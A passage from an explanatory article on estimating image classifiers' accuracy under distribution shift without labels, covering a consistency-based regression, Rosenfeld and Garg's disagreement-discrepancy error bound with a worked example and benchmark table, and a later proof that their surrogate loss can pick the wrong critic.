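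Bottman and colleagues then fitted a line from consistency to accuracy with 11 of the models and applied it to the twelfth. The average error was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for self-consistency. The estimate uses no labels for the twelfth model, but it uses the other models' accuracies on the same questions. Anyone who has the labels for those questions can score the twelfth model directly. The method would be useful to someone who has the published scores but not the labels, or who knows that the same line applies to new questions. Bottman and colleagues did not test whether it does.

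### Using disagreement to limit the error

Some users care more about avoiding a large overestimate of accuracy than about getting a good estimate on average. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) developed a method for them in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. It trains a new model, the critic, rather than comparing existing ones. The critic learns to agree with the network on ID data and disagree with it as much as possible on OOD data. Its predictions represent one possible set of true labels, chosen so that the network does badly.

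The method starts from an identity. For any classifier, OOD error equals ID error plus the amount by which its disagreement with the true labels grows between the two datasets. That growth is unknown, but the corresponding growth for the critic is measurable without OOD labels. The main assumption is that the critic's is at least as large. With n labelled ID inputs, k OOD inputs and an allowed failure probability p, the bound is then

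OOD error ≤ ID error + (critic's OOD disagreement − critic's ID disagreement) + √((n + 4k) × ln(1/p) / (2nk)).

The square-root term allows for sampling error. Suppose a network has an ID error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of ID inputs and 28% of OOD inputs. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and p = 0.01, the square-root term is 3.4 points. The OOD error is then at most 10 + (28 − 3) + 3.4 = 38.4%, so the accuracy is at least 61.6%. With only 68 OOD inputs, the size of the smallest test set in the study, the square-root term alone would be almost 19 points.

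Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that their assumption is almost the same as their conclusion, since the bound holds exactly when the assumption does, apart from sampling error. But the assumption is a condition that people can reason about. The critic is a linear classifier on the network's features or class scores. If no such classifier can disagree with the network much more on the new data than on the original data, then either the network's error has not grown much or the true labels follow a rule too complicated for such a classifier to express.

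The researchers tested the method on 11 image benchmarks. The next table gives each method's mean absolute error in percentage points and the share of cases where it did not overestimate accuracy. The last two columns are for networks trained with domain-adversarial training, which makes the features of ID and OOD inputs hard to tell apart.

| Method | Error | Not too high | Error, adversarial training | Not too high, adversarial training |
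|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 10.8 | 2% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% | 10.9 | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 | 18% |
| Bound, critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Bound, critic on class scores | 15.0 | 99% | 9.4 | 75% |
| The same, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 6.4 | 42% |

ATC overestimated accuracy in 70% of the ordinary cases, by an average of 8.4 points in those cases. The bound on class scores almost never overestimated accuracy, but it was typically 15 points too low. That may be acceptable to a user who needs to know that accuracy is above 60%, but it is little help in choosing between two networks a few points apart. The comparison did not include ALine.

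Rosenfeld and Garg also tried to make the other estimates safer by scaling or lowering them. They chose the adjustment using all but one of the datasets, then applied it to the remaining one. The adjusted estimates were still somewhat less reliable than intended, and their average error became larger than the bound's.

Domain-adversarial training weakens the bound for a reason the researchers predicted. A critic that agrees with the network on ID inputs and disagrees with it on OOD inputs could also be used to tell the two kinds of input apart. If training has removed the features that distinguish them, no such critic exists, even when the network is wrong on many of the OOD inputs.

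If the hospital's patches look just like the training patches and only the definition of tumour has changed, the same reasoning implies that every critic disagrees with the network about equally often on both sets. The bound then stays near the ID error while the true error rises by 20 points. If the patches also look different, the bound may still hold under the new definition, because a critic could disagree with the network on enough additional patches without identifying the borderline growth.

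Finding a good critic is also harder than it first appeared. Training can't directly maximise the number of disagreements, because that number changes in jumps. It uses a smooth substitute instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that Rosenfeld and Garg's substitute can lead to the wrong critic, even with unlimited data and a critic of any form. A weaker critic lowers the bound on the error, so the bound looks better but is less safe. Marchant and colleagues designed a substitute without this flaw. It found more disagreement than existing ones in almost 80% of their tests, which makes their bounds more cautious in those cases.
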